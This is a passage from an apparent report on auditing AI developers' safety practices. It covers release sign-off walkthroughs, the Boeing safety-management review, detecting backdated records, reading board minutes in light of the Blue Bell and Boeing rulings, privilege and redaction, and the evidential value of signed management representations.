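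The scale seems well suited to forecasting, where nobody expects every forecast to be right and the quality of the process matters over time. It suits release sign-offs much less well. A reviewer might reasonably call a process consistent if the head of safety approved 19 of 20 releases, even though the one released without approval could be the dangerous model.

### Following one case from start to finish

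With either method, the auditor still has to find out how staff do the work. One way is a walkthrough, which Homewood and colleagues describe as a reviewer following a workflow in person through all its steps and noting who is responsible for each.

For the release sign-off, the auditor might pick a model that the company released in May. The release manager opens the ticket while the auditor watches. A tester shows where the raw results are and how she turned them into the report. The head of safety explains what she looked at before she approved it. Finally, an engineer uses a test system to show what happens if someone tries to deploy a model without an approved ticket. At each step, the auditor notes who did what, when and in which system, and compares this with the procedure.

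The most useful questions are often about exceptions. If the auditor asks what happens when the head of safety can't be reached, the engineer may mention an emergency override. The auditor may then find that the procedure doesn't mention the override and that the settings allow twelve people to use it. Or the tester may explain that the team settles disagreements about results in a chat channel before anyone opens a ticket, so the tickets never record them.

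The auditor should choose the case, because a developer would naturally offer its tidiest one. A release that ran late, or that a deputy approved, is likely to show more about the control than a routine release. A walkthrough covers only one occasion, so it can show that the control's design has a gap or that staff carried out the control at least once. To learn whether they did so throughout the year, the auditor has to test more releases.

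The more ambitious option of Homewood and colleagues does not include walkthroughs. A reviewer who followed it would have the procedures, the tickets and interviews with staff, but would have to rely on the staff's account of how the steps fit together. The extra disclosure a walkthrough requires is probably justified for the one or two controls on which a release depends, such as the sign-off and the deployment lock. The auditor can watch the walkthrough at the company's premises without taking copies away.

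### Boeing's written safety system

Boeing's written safety procedures underwent an unusually large review. In a 2020 law, Congress required an expert panel to examine safety management at companies that certify parts of their own airliners for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024, and its findings appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

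Panel members reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, including over 100 policies and procedures, and seven surveys by the company and two unions. They also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees. The Boeing interviewees came from six locations and ranged from line workers to senior executives and a board member. The panel reported 27 findings and made 53 recommendations.

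The documented procedures of Boeing's safety management system reflected the frameworks of the FAA and of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation. In 2020 the FAA accepted the system for Boeing's commercial airplane unit. A reviewer who compared the documents with the standards would probably have passed it.

In interviews and union surveys, however, many employees did not demonstrate knowledge of the safety management system, its purpose or its procedures. The panel thought that the writers of the system's documentation had concentrated on complying with the regulators' requirements, and that the average employee could not learn their own role from it. Boeing counted how many people had completed training on the system but did not measure whether they were competent afterwards. An AI developer that reported 100% completion of its safety training would be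 offering the same kind of evidence.

Boeing's governing document listed an internal online portal, Speak Up, as a preferred way to report safety concerns. Employees doubted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers, but concerns reported that way did not consistently reach the safety management system. An auditor who counted the entries in the official system would therefore have missed an unknown number of concerns. Similarly, if engineers at an AI developer raise worries about a model mainly in private messages to their managers, an almost empty incident log is very weak evidence that they have few concerns.

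Boeing had also reorganised the unit whose members act for the FAA, partly to protect their independence. Some of its engineers told the panel that they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The written procedures that the panel reviewed still referred to the previous structure, and none defined how work was done in the new one. An auditor with only the new organisation chart and the procedures would have seen that they disagreed, but not which of them the engineers were following.

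The panel asked Boeing for measures of whether its efforts to improve that unit were working, and Boeing provided none. Panel members concluded that the company was not actively monitoring those efforts. This inference is fair, but a document showing that nobody had checked would be stronger evidence.

The panel's findings are strongest on what employees understood and which channels they used. The panel did not set out to test whether staff had performed each step on specific occasions, and a mechanic who can't explain the company's safety management system may still follow the instructions for his own task. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

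The FAA agreed in September 2024 with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA itself and two for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### What safety audits miss

Boeing could be an unusual case. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) provide broader evidence in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, a study of 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for counterfactual statements, in which investigators described what could have happened but didn't. An example would be that a better audit could have found a faulty valve. They used these statements to identify nine ways audits fail, which they sorted into four groups.

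In the first group, auditors misjudged how serious a threat was. In the second, audits did not lead to timely action on known problems that were getting worse. In the third, there was confusion about what an audit was for and what it covered. In the fourth, audits paid too little attention to critical hazards. Some focused more on paperwork than on operations, and others "failed silently", missing threats while praising the company's performance.

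The study covers only accidents, so it cannot show how often audits fail or how many accidents they prevent. Investigators also write with hindsight, and a warning sign that is obvious after an explosion may have been one of hundreds beforehand. The findings are still useful as a list of mistakes to avoid.

The corrective actions that follow an audit also help show what it achieved. *Audit masquerade*, a second paper by Hutchinson, examined 327 corrective actions. He discussed it on The Safety of Work, a podcast about safety research, and the episode's notes describe the connection between audits and physical safety improvements as weak. When asked whether audits improve the safety of work, he answered, "Possibly, but it depends." These are brief notes on an interview with the researcher himself, so they deserve less weight than the study of accident reports, but they are consistent with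 it.

Suppose an auditor finds that an AI developer released two models without the head of safety's approval. The company could rewrite the procedure to stress the importance of approval, and the auditor could close the finding on receiving the new version, even though staff were already ignoring the old one. Or the company could change the deployment system so that engineers can't release a model without an approved ticket. An auditor who returns the following year should therefore test the control again, not just check that the finding was closed.

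In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander use "probative blindness" to describe how safety activities can provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. They find it in daily safety work as well as in hindsight analysis of accidents. By this reasoning, a weak audit can be worse than none, because a board with a clean report on the written procedure may not ask the questions it might have asked if it knew nobody had checked the release process.

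Accident research comes mostly from industries with machinery and physical hazards, where an inspector may find no trace of how someone tightened a bolt last March. AI developers do much of their work in software, which routinely records who changed what and when. An auditor therefore has a better chance of finding out how an AI company carried out a deployment, provided that the company kept its logs.

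### Whether the records are genuine

The more weight auditors give to execution records, the more reason a company has to produce them. A team that skipped its quarterly threat-model review in June could write one in November and date it June, or copy the previous quarter's review and change a few words. Someone could also approve ten old tickets in one afternoon. With a language model, one employee could write a year's worth of plausible reviews in a morning.

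Records written late can still be honest. Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers complete an internal review before the outside one, so that they can find and resolve problems. If a developer finds that an approval is missing, it can add a note, with the current date, that says so and records what staff remember about the approval. An auditor can use such a note with caution. Backdating the original form would be fabrication, even if the head of safety had approved the release at the time.

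An auditor can start with version history. Many document systems keep earlier versions and record who made each change, so an auditor can check whether a review dated June existed in June and which version of a procedure was in force on the day of a release. This is difficult when changes are poorly recorded. When Boeing revised its main safety management manual between 2022 and 2023, it described the revision only as "Major Rewrite" and marked no individual changes. A document can also be reissued with a new date but no change to its content. Boeing's revised safety policy of January 2024 had new signatures but the same text as the August 2023 version.

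Metadata, the information a computer stores about a file, can expose crude backdating. If a report is dated June but its file was created in November, the difference needs an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, since copying a file to a new system can give it a new creation date. Metadata can also be false, because a person who controls a computer can change its clock. In Git, a widely used system for tracking changes to code, users can set the date on their own changes and rewrite the history afterwards. The auditor should therefore prefer dates from a system the record's author doesn't control, such as the email server that delivered the report or a backup made that summer.

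Records are also stronger evidence when the auditor oversees their retrieval. If an employee sends a folder of 20 approvals, the auditor can't tell whether she left out other tickets or edited the ones she sent. The auditor can instead ask for read-only access to the ticketing system and search it, or sit beside an administrator who does. The auditor should specify the search terms and dates, note the number of results, and open the tickets in the system itself, because screenshots don't include the log of edits.

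This check has a weakness too, as an administrator may be able to alter the ticketing system's database. A developer could guard against this by depositing a cryptographic hash of each important record with an outside party on the day staff create the record. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. An auditor can later recompute the hash and compare it with the deposited one to check whether anyone has altered the record since. The outside party doesn't need to see the record, so the developer can keep its contents confidential. The method can't show that the record was accurate when staff created it.

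An auditor can detect some fabrications from the records alone. Possible signs include approvals entered a minute apart, identical comments on different models, a signature from a day when the signatory was on leave, or a form that the company introduced only after the date on the record. A review dated June that mentions an incident from the following August is hard to explain innocently. Very tidy records are also worth checking, because people working over a year tend to miss a deadline, misspell a name or disagree with each other. A file with none of this may have been written by one person in one sitting.

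Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may also respond to audits by moving sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace. The tickets would then be genuine but contain no objections. Checking dates and files would not reveal this, so the auditor has to ask the people involved whether anyone argued against the release, and where.

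## What do board minutes show about oversight of safety?

If someone at an AI developer argued against a release, the objection may have reached the board of directors. Directors can normally overrule or replace the chief executive, so they may be the last people in the company who can stop a release the chief executive wants. The board's minutes may show what the directors did about the objection, but whoever writes the minutes decides what to include and usually leaves out most of the discussion.

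### How a company writes its minutes

Minutes typically give the date, the people present, the papers they received and the exact wording of any decision, but only a short summary of each item. The company secretary or a lawyer takes notes and writes a draft, which the chair and the company's general counsel may then edit. The directors approve the final version, often at their next meeting, and the company may then throw away the notes and drafts.

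An auditor should check when the directors approved the minutes as well as when they met. Suppose a board discusses a new model on 10 May, the company releases it on 20 May, and on 2 June criminals use it in a large cyberattack. If the board approves the May minutes on 15 June, anyone who edited the draft after 2 June knew which warnings had turned out to matter. A draft saved on 12 May would be better evidence of what the board discussed.

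The minutes may record only that the directors received an update on model safety. To find out what the update contained, the auditor needs the board papers, which are the reports and slides that directors get before a meeting. If the testers reported that a model completed seven of ten hacking tasks, but the board's slide described its cyber performance as "within the expected range", the directors would have voted without knowing an important test result. The auditor would discover this only by comparing the slide with the test report. The date the papers went out also matters, because directors are unlikely to read 200 pages properly the night before a meeting.

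Boards leave much of their detailed work to committees. A safety committee might spend two hours on test results that the full board then covers in five minutes, so the committee's minutes and papers may be more useful than the board's. The auditor also needs the document that sets out the committee's powers. An auditor who asked only for board minutes could miss discussions in bodies outside the board, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

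Directors can also make a decision without meeting, by signing a written consent that contains its text. The consent shows what they agreed to and when each of them signed, but there are no minutes because there was no meeting. This is fine for routine decisions such as opening a bank account, but if the directors approved the release of a powerful model this way, the auditor should ask what they had read and whether they could put questions to anyone before signing. To check for missing decisions, the auditor can ask for the calendar of meetings and a numbered list of resolutions and consents, and compare both with the list of releases.

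### Reading the minutes of a release decision

An auditor can begin with the agenda. If safety appears only after something has gone wrong, the board is probably reacting to problems rather than watching for them. A standing item is a better sign, although one that always comes last may get only whatever time is left.

The auditor next has to establish what the directors heard. If the minutes record the chief executive telling them that the head of safety had approved a release, they are good evidence that he said so but very weak evidence that she approved it, because the minute-taker wrote down his statement without checking it. The auditor still has to find her approval in the ticketing system. A false statement to the board would be a serious finding in itself, and the auditor would need both records to make it.

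It is harder to find out whether anyone challenged the proposal, because minute-takers often write only that "a discussion followed", which could mean one polite question or a long argument. Minutes are more informative when they record that the board asked for another test, postponed a vote, attached a condition to its approval or split when it voted. An unbroken series of unanimous approvals is a good reason to interview the directors, though it doesn't prove that the board was passive, since executives may have dealt with the directors' objections before the votes.

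The exact verb in the decision matters too. A board that "noted" a release plan has not approved it, so noting the plan does not satisfy a safety framework that requires board approval.

The auditor should also read later minutes and board papers to check that directors received what they asked for. If they asked in March for a second opinion on a model's biological-weapons tests, those records should show that they received it. Requests can go unanswered, especially when the company has released the model in the meantime.

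### Blue Bell's missing discussions

An American lawsuit over contaminated ice cream depended on what board minutes left out. Blue Bell Creameries, one of the country's largest ice cream manufacturers, had an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in early 2015, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, requested the company's records and then sued its directors and two of its executives.

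In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a case that a lower court had dismissed. Chief Justice Strine compared the minutes of Blue Bell's board with what the company's managers knew at the time.

| Board meeting | What managers knew around then | What the minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2014 | Five positive listeria tests in 2013; two positive reports on samples from the Oklahoma plant in the previous ten days | Nothing about the tests |
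| February and March 2014 | The same results | Nothing about listeria |
| 29 April 2014 | More positive listeria tests that month, and three tests for coliform bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations, and a good report from the Texas environmental regulator |
| 30 September 2014 | Repeated positive tests, reaching ten over the year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
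| 19 February 2015 | Texas health officials had reported positive tests six days earlier | Nothing about listeria |
| 25 February 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall two days earlier | The first discussion of the problem |

These facts come from the complaint and the documents it drew on, and no court had yet tested them at trial.

Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no schedule for the board to consider it and no process that required managers to report on it. Nothing in the minutes suggested that directors discussed the subject regularly or had heard about the warning signs. Managers had also given the board some favourable information, but not important reports that were much less favourable.

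From this, the court inferred that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Under a line of Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable reporting system and then monitor it. Directors who make no such effort can breach their duty of loyalty to the company. Strine held that the complaint supported an inference that Blue Bell's directors had made no such effort, so Marchand could go on to seek more evidence.

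The lower court had seen much of the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, written procedures for complaints and an outside laboratory, and its managers regularly reported to the board on operations. The court took Marchand's complaint to be that the monitoring had worked badly, not that there was none. Strine answered that following food regulations showed what managers were doing, not what the board was monitoring, and that managers at any company probably mention some operational issue at every board meeting. His answer is convincing, and it also applies to AI developers. An "operations update" that covers customer numbers, hiring and a new data centre is not evidence that directors oversee safety.

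The legal test is much easier to pass than an audit should be. The court asked only whether the directors had tried. It cited an unsuccessful suit against the directors of General Motors, brought after customers had died. GM's board had a system for receiving reports about risk, and the plaintiffs only thought it should have been better. An AI developer whose safety committee met every quarter and accepted every report without question would probably be safe from this kind of lawsuit. An auditor would still want to know whether the reports were accurate and whether the committee had ever changed a decision.

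Two votes after the outbreak show why an auditor should be careful with recorded decisions. In February 2016, Blue Bell's board voted to separate the jobs of chief executive and chairman. Paul Kruse held both, and he threatened to resign as chief executive. The board then voted again and gave him back both jobs. An auditor who read only the first vote would wrongly conclude that the jobs had been separated. The two votes together also show how much power Kruse had over the board, which an organisation chart would not show.

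Only two directors held out in the second vote, and one was W.J. Rankin, a former finance chief. The lower court took his vote as a sign that he was independent of the Kruse family, but the Supreme Court disagreed. According to the complaint, Rankin owed his whole career to the family, which had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. Deciding whether to sue someone is a much bigger step than voting against him on a governance question. By the same reasoning, a director of an AI developer who once voted against the chief executive on a budget might not oppose him over a flagship model.

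### When silence counts as evidence

The Delaware court had to draw every reasonable inference in Marchand's favour because it was deciding only whether his case could continue. An auditor has no such duty. When the minutes don't mention a discussion, that is weak evidence by itself that it didn't happen, since minute-takers leave out most of what directors talk about.

In Blue Bell's case, the silence is much harder to explain away. The April and September minutes included good news about regulators and sanitation, so the minute-taker evidently thought such matters worth recording. Managers had bad news to report before several of the meetings, and the subject was critical to a company that sold almost nothing but ice cream. The silence also lasted for more than a year, too long to be explained by directors running out of time at a single meeting.

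An auditor of an AI developer can look for a similar pattern by first listing the year's serious safety events from test reports, incident logs and tickets, with the date managers learned of each. These might include a model that reached a danger threshold, a safeguard that failed a test, or a release that the head of safety opposed. The auditor would then check whether each event appears in the next board minutes, committee minutes or board papers. If the board heard about only three of eight events, and all three had ended well, the choice of which events to report would be more worrying than the low number.

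Silence in the minutes may still have an innocent explanation. The chair may have phoned each director on the day of the incident, the board may have left such incidents to a committee, or managers may have hidden the problem from the directors. The Delaware opinion cites *Desimone v. Barrows*, in which the court dismissed a claim against directors whose managers had deliberately hidden the backdating of stock options from the audit committee. In a case like that, silence in the minutes is evidence against the managers more than against the board. The auditor would need to ask who prepared the board papers and what they knew at the time.

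### Boeing, and minutes written for a court

In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders pursue a claim similar to the one in *Marchand* against Boeing's directors over the two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. Two years earlier, lawyers had reason to see *Marchand* as a problem mainly for the food industry, and Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* warned of new challenges for the directors of food and beverage companies.

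According to the legal analysis website JD Supra, the shareholders accused Boeing's board of failing to oversee aircraft safety and of wrongly focusing on rapid production. The court concluded that they had successfully alleged that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability for the company's losses from the crashes. The board then agreed to settle for $237.5 million. The size of the settlement gives other directors a strong reason to care about what their minutes contain, although it did not establish that the allegations were true.

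These cases apply less clearly to AI developers. Blue Bell had to follow detailed federal and state food safety rules, and the court said the board's failure concerned "a compliance issue intrinsically critical to the company's business operation". Many of an AI developer's safety commitments are voluntary, so its directors could argue that breaking one is not a compliance issue in the legal sense. But a company that sells little besides access to its models resembles Blue Bell more than a large conglomerate does. The auditor doesn't need to settle the legal question, because the developer's framework provides criteria for the audit.

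Both decisions changed the advice that boards receive about their records. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) told directors to make sure that their "efforts and records" reflected the priority of truly critical subjects. After the Boeing decision, Weil Gotshal (2021), another law firm, stressed the importance of documenting safety oversight in a form that the company can produce when shareholders demand its records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. For the purposes of litigation, the firm thought this perhaps even more important than the reminder to oversee safety in the first place. (Delaware amended Section 220 in 2025, so advice from 2021 is not a safe guide to what shareholders can demand now.)

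The advice is sensible, and a board that follows it may well pay more attention to safety, but it also makes good minutes less informative. A standing item on product safety was a fairly good sign before 2019 that some director cared about it, whereas now it may only mean that the company followed legal advice. An auditor should give more weight to records that nobody would create for a court, such as a director's email complaining that test results are late, or a launch date that moved after a board meeting.

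### What people stop writing down

Lawyers who expect a lawsuit want minutes detailed enough to show that the directors did their job, but with nothing a plaintiff could quote in court. This leads to phrases such as "robust discussion", which suggest effort but reveal nothing about what was said. The real argument may take place in a phone call between two directors, over dinner, or in a private session after the secretary has left.

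The people who write the board papers can become cautious in the same way. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe might write "this is not ready" to a colleague, but "some residual risks remain" in a paper that an auditor, a regulator or a journalist might one day read. If her manager then shortens the paper, the directors may read only that testing is complete and not learn of her objection, even though nobody has lied.

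Outside reviews can also make employees more open. Homewood and colleagues warn of self-censorship, but they also cite research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about compliance problems they had not shared with upper management. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what employees expect to happen to their answers. An engineer is more likely to speak freely if the auditor interviews her alone and doesn't give her name to her manager.

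A company can make omissions harder by deciding in advance what the minutes of every release decision must contain. For example, the board could require them to list the test results directors saw, the alternatives they considered, any objection by a director or the head of safety, the answer to it, and the date by which someone has to report back. A secretary can leave an objection out of ordinary minutes without writing anything false. If the minutes had a fixed heading for objections, the secretary would have to write "none" to hide one, and an interview with the person who objected would show that the entry was wrong.

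This would not help with conversations that were never brought to the meeting. The auditor can roughly estimate how much the minutes omit by comparing their length with that of the meeting. A page and a half of minutes for a four-hour discussion is quite normal, but it means the auditor has to rely mostly on other evidence for what the directors said.

Interviews with directors are the obvious source for what the minutes leave out. The auditor should interview them one at a time, without executives present, and ask about particular decisions, including whether they requested anything they didn't receive and whether anyone wanted something kept out of the minutes. Former directors may be franker than current ones, though they may also have a grievance. Directors could be personally liable, and people tend to remember asking harder questions than they did, so the auditor should check their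 accounts. If a director recalls pressing the chief executive about cyber risks in May, for example, the auditor should check whether another director remembers it and whether anyone sent her an answer.

### Privilege and redaction

Lawyers often attend board meetings, and the minutes may summarise their advice. In the United States, attorney–client privilege generally lets a company refuse to disclose confidential communications with its lawyers that were made to seek or give legal advice. The company can lose, or "waive", this privilege by showing the advice to an outsider, and an external auditor may well count as one.

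Suppose the minutes record a lawyer's opinion that releasing a model would breach the company's published safety framework. If the company shows this passage to its auditor and the model later causes serious harm, the victims may argue that the company has waived legal privilege and must show them the passage too. The rules on waiver vary by court and country, and a confidentiality agreement with the auditor may not prevent it. The company therefore has reason to be careful about sharing such passages, even if it has done nothing wrong.

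Companies usually protect privileged material in board minutes by redacting the legal advice. This is reasonable as long as they redact only the advice. A lawyer's presence does not make a whole discussion privileged, and test results do not become privileged just because the general counsel presents them. But the company's lawyers choose what to redact, and they may be tempted to remove anything embarrassing.

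An auditor can't read redacted text, but can ask for a log that gives the date, agenda item, lawyer involved, general subject and reason for each redaction. One short redaction under "pending litigation" is not unusual. If the company has blacked out most of the discussion of a model's release, the auditor should ask for the underlying facts from other sources, such as the test report and the head of safety's ticket. The board could also have a lawyer from a different firm, acting for the company, check the redactions and confirm in writing that they cover only legal advice. This would give the auditor some independent support for the redactions without revealing the advice.

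Homewood and colleagues mention document review rooms, escorts, and procedures for checking material in and out as ways to protect sensitive information. If auditors read the minutes at the company's offices, these measures make the minutes harder to copy or leak. They don't necessarily prevent waiver of legal privilege, because the auditor has still seen any legal advice in the minutes. A company that relies on a reading room should therefore redact that advice first. It should also let the auditor take notes of dates, decisions and missing items, since otherwise the auditor will have little to support a conclusion.

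Homewood and colleagues suggest involving the legal team early, so that questions about confidentiality and access don't delay the review. It would be best to agree on redaction rules before anyone selects the meetings, because a lawyer who already knows that the auditor is interested in, say, the May meeting has a stronger incentive to interpret the rules as allowing more redaction.

### How much of the minutes an auditor should see

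Gomez and colleagues argue for unrestricted access to records such as board minutes, starting from the professional standard that internal auditors should be able to see everything they need for their work. They describe the aim of a governance-level audit as verifying that the right people make the right decisions with the right information. An auditor could hardly do this for a board without reading its minutes and papers.

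But they underestimate what a frontier AI developer's board papers may contain when they expect disclosure to cause little more than embarrassment. The papers might describe an unreleased model, a weakness in the company's security or the date of the next launch. Homewood and colleagues give release schedules as an example of sensitive commercial information. They also cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider from Amazon Web Services identified a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive banking data held by Capital One. An auditor can read board papers without taking them away.

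Disclosing minutes also carries a legal risk, since Blue Bell's minutes helped a shareholder, Marchand, sue its directors. But Marchand got the records by requesting them as a shareholder, without an auditor's help. If a plaintiff can obtain ordinary minutes anyway, a company gains little legal protection by keeping them from its auditor. The company has good reason to remove privileged legal advice from the minutes, but privilege is a poor reason to withhold the rest.

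The argument for unrestricted access is strongest for the internal auditors whom Gomez and colleagues have in mind. A company can usually share legal advice with employees who need it for their work without waiving privilege, so an internal auditor may be able to read the minutes in full. Gomez and colleagues suggest that access to highly sensitive material in general could be limited to the internal auditors, or even to the head of internal audit, while outside specialists rely on validated answers. If minutes were handled this way, the outside specialists would depend on an employee of the company they are auditing. They could reduce this problem by choosing which meetings to ask about and writing the questions themselves.

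External auditors should still get the complete series of minutes and papers for the period, with only the legal advice removed. Extracts can mislead even if the developer selects every passage that mentions safety. An auditor who had received such extracts from Blue Bell in late 2014 would have read that a regulator's report was good and that a sanitation audit had gone well.

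## What is a signed management representation worth?

An auditor can't be sure that a developer has handed over all of its minutes, tickets and test reports. One obvious step is to ask the managers who supplied the records whether they are complete, and to have them sign their answer.

Financial auditors get signed representations from managers in every audit, in a letter addressed to the auditor. They do this under International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 580, which countries adopt with small changes. Under the Australian version, the AUASB's *ASA 580 Written Representations* (2018), the accounts don't count as representations. By the same logic, an AI developer's published safety report wouldn't count either.

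### Who signs, and when

The auditor must request the letter from managers who are responsible for the accounts and know about the matters it covers, usually the chief executive and the chief financial officer. At an AI developer, the natural signatories would be the chief executive and the head of safety. A general counsel who drafted the letter but has not read the test reports would be a poor choice. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018) adds that the most critical representations should come from those charged with governance, typically the board, rather than from management.

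Signatories don't need first-hand knowledge of everything. They can ask specialists, such as staff engineers or lawyers, and the auditor can ask the signatories to confirm in the letter that they made appropriate inquiries. Managers may also add that they are signing "to the best of our knowledge and belief". The Irish standard doesn't treat this as a refusal to make the representations, provided the auditor has found no evidence that they are wrong. The phrase is fair, since people can't vouch for what they can't know, but it also allows a head of safety who never asked her staff about incidents to sign truthfully that she knows of none.

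The letter's date should be as close as practicable to that of the auditor's report, and never after it, because the auditor is concerned with events up to the date of the report. If an AI developer's managers sign on 1 March, a safeguard fails on 20 March and the auditor reports on 31 March, the letter doesn't cover the failure, and the auditor would need an updated letter.

The letter also has to cover the whole period under audit. Managers who joined partway through sometimes object that they can't speak for the earlier months, but AUASB requires the auditor to ask them anyway. If an AI developer's head of safety is new, the auditor should probably also try to interview her predecessor.

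### Why auditors need the letter but can't rely on it alone

Every letter must include two general representations. One is that management has fulfilled its responsibility for preparing the accounts under the relevant rules. The other is that it has given the auditor all the relevant information and access they agreed on, and has recorded all transactions.

The auditor can request additional specific representations, and other standards require some. In the sample letter for ISA 580 (from a copy hosted by SPREP, a Pacific environmental organisation), management states that it has disclosed all known breaches of relevant laws and all allegations of fraud affecting the accounts, including those from former employees.

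Auditors need the letter because they can't tell from other evidence whether management has held something back. They can search for missing documents, but no matter how many they find, they still have to ask management before concluding that it has handed over everything relevant.

A signed representation letter is never sufficient evidence by itself. The people who sign it are the ones whose work the auditor is examining, and they may be mistaken or have a reason to lie. Even a letter that seems reliable doesn't reduce the other work. An auditor who planned to check the approvals for all 20 of a developer's releases must still check all 20 after the chief executive has vouched for them.

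Representations about management's intentions are the hardest to verify, because there may be little other evidence. AUASB suggests considering whether management has carried out its stated intentions in the past, why it chose a particular course of action, and whether it can follow it. If a developer promises to hold back a model until a safeguard is ready, the auditor can find out what happened the last time a safeguard was late.

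### Refusals and contradictions

Suppose the managers sign that they have listed every deployment, but the auditor learns from a computing bill that 3,000 employees use a model that isn't on the list. Under ISA 580, the auditor has to do more work to resolve the contradiction. If someone forgot an internal tool, the auditor should doubt the care that went into the list and rebuild it from the logs. If an executive took the model off the list, the auditor should also doubt the other records that came from that executive. In serious cases, the auditor may decide that the risk of misrepresentation is too high to carry out an audit, and withdraw.

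If managers refuse to sign, the auditor must discuss it with them, reassess their integrity and decide how the refusal affects the audit. If they refuse to give either of the two general representations, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, which means stating that they cannot give one. This is because if managers won't confirm that they have handed over the relevant information, the gap could affect any part of the accounts. The auditor must also disclaim an opinion if managers sign but the auditor doubts their integrity enough to consider these two representations unreliable. The auditor has more discretion when managers refuse a more specific statement.

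Management can change the wording of a representation without refusing to give it. In one of the standard's examples, management confirms that it has provided all relevant information except for records destroyed in a fire. The auditor can accept this as reliable, but has to consider how much the fire destroyed. An AI developer's managers might make an exception for chat messages that the company deletes after 30 days. That would be honest, and the auditor would then know to find out how many release decisions staff had discussed in those chats.

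### Six statements an AI developer could sign

ISA 580 applies to financial statements. For other subjects, auditors use ISAE 3000, which CPA Australia's *Non-financial information assurance* calls the overarching standard for all non-financial engagements. The standard covers attestation engagements, which the AUASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2017) defines as engagements where someone other than the assurance practitioner evaluates the subject. For example, a developer could assess its own compliance with its safety framework, and an outside firm would then examine that assessment.

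The outside firm would ask for written representations here too, including one that management has provided all the relevant information it knows of. The AUASB version of the standard requires the firm to consider changing its conclusion or withdrawing if it can't achieve one of the standard's objectives. METR's checklists and questionnaires for AI developers are a less formal way to get similar statements.

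The six representations below are invented examples of what a chief executive and a head of safety might sign at the end of a year.

| Draft representation | Where an auditor can check it | How much depends on management's word |
|---|---|---|
| We have given you a dated list of every model that customers or our own staff could use this year. | Deployment logs, computing bills, access permissions | Little |
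| We have given you all results of dangerous-capability tests on these models, including tests we stopped or repeated. | Logs of the testing system, outside testers' own copies | Little, if the logs are complete |
| We have disclosed every serious safety or security incident we know of, including those still under investigation. | Incident tickets, customer complaints, reports by outside researchers | Some, since staff may have handled an incident by phone |
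| We have disclosed every case in which we waived, postponed or departed from a requirement of our safety framework. | Release tickets, test dates, board papers | Some, since managers may have agreed informally to read a requirement loosely |
| We have not pressed anyone to change or withhold a test result or a safety objection, and we know of nobody who has. | Interviews, anonymous staff surveys | Most |
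| We do not intend to weaken the safeguards described to you in the next six months. | Product plans, past conduct | Nearly all |

Most of these statements need their terms defined before anyone signs. Accountants broadly agree on what a transaction is, but two engineers may disagree about whether a model that briefly ignored its safeguards in a test caused a "serious incident". The letter could define a serious incident as, for example, any event that led the company to restrict a model or notify a customer.

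The first two statements are easy to check, so managers would be foolish to lie about them if they expect the auditor to check. An auditor who accepts these statements without checking, to save time, removes that deterrent. There is little other evidence for the last two, which makes a signature more useful to the auditor but also makes it safer for managers to lie.

### How far a signature should change an auditor's mind

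Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor is 80% confident that a developer has disclosed all its deployments. Managers sign a statement saying so 99% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Their signature should then raise the auditor's confidence to about 87%.

Now imagine 1,000 such claims. Of the 800 that are true, managers sign 792 and refuse to sign 8. Of the 200 that are false, they sign 120 and refuse to sign 80. The auditor therefore sees 912 signatures, of which 792 are on true claims, and 88 refusals, of which 8 concern true claims. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

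Belief after a signature = (0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.792 / 0.912 ≈ 87%

Belief after a refusal = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.008 / 0.088 ≈ 9%

The signature raises the probability that the claim is true by only about seven percentage points, because managers usually sign whether or not it is true. A refusal is much stronger evidence, because managers whose claims are true almost never refuse. In this example, most of the benefit of asking for a letter comes from the few cases in which a manager refuses to sign.

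The result depends mainly on the 60%, which combines two kinds of false signature. Some managers know the claim is false and lie, while others sign in good faith because nobody has told them about the missing deployment. Suppose managers are unaware of the problem in half of the 200 false cases. They sign 99 of those 100, the same rate as for true claims. In the other 100 cases, they know the claim is false and sign 21, which brings the total to 120 false signatures.

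| Assumption | False claims signed, out of 200 | Belief after a signature | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example as it stands | 120 | 87% | 9% |
| Nobody knowingly signs a false claim | 99 | 89% | 7% |
| Managers ask around first, and are unaware in only 20 of the 200 false cases | 58 | 93% | 5% |
| Both of these changes | 20 | 98% | 4% |
| Managers sign 95% of false claims | 190 | 81% | 44% |
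| Heavy penalties: managers sign 10% of false claims, but only 85% of true ones | 20 | 97% | 40% |

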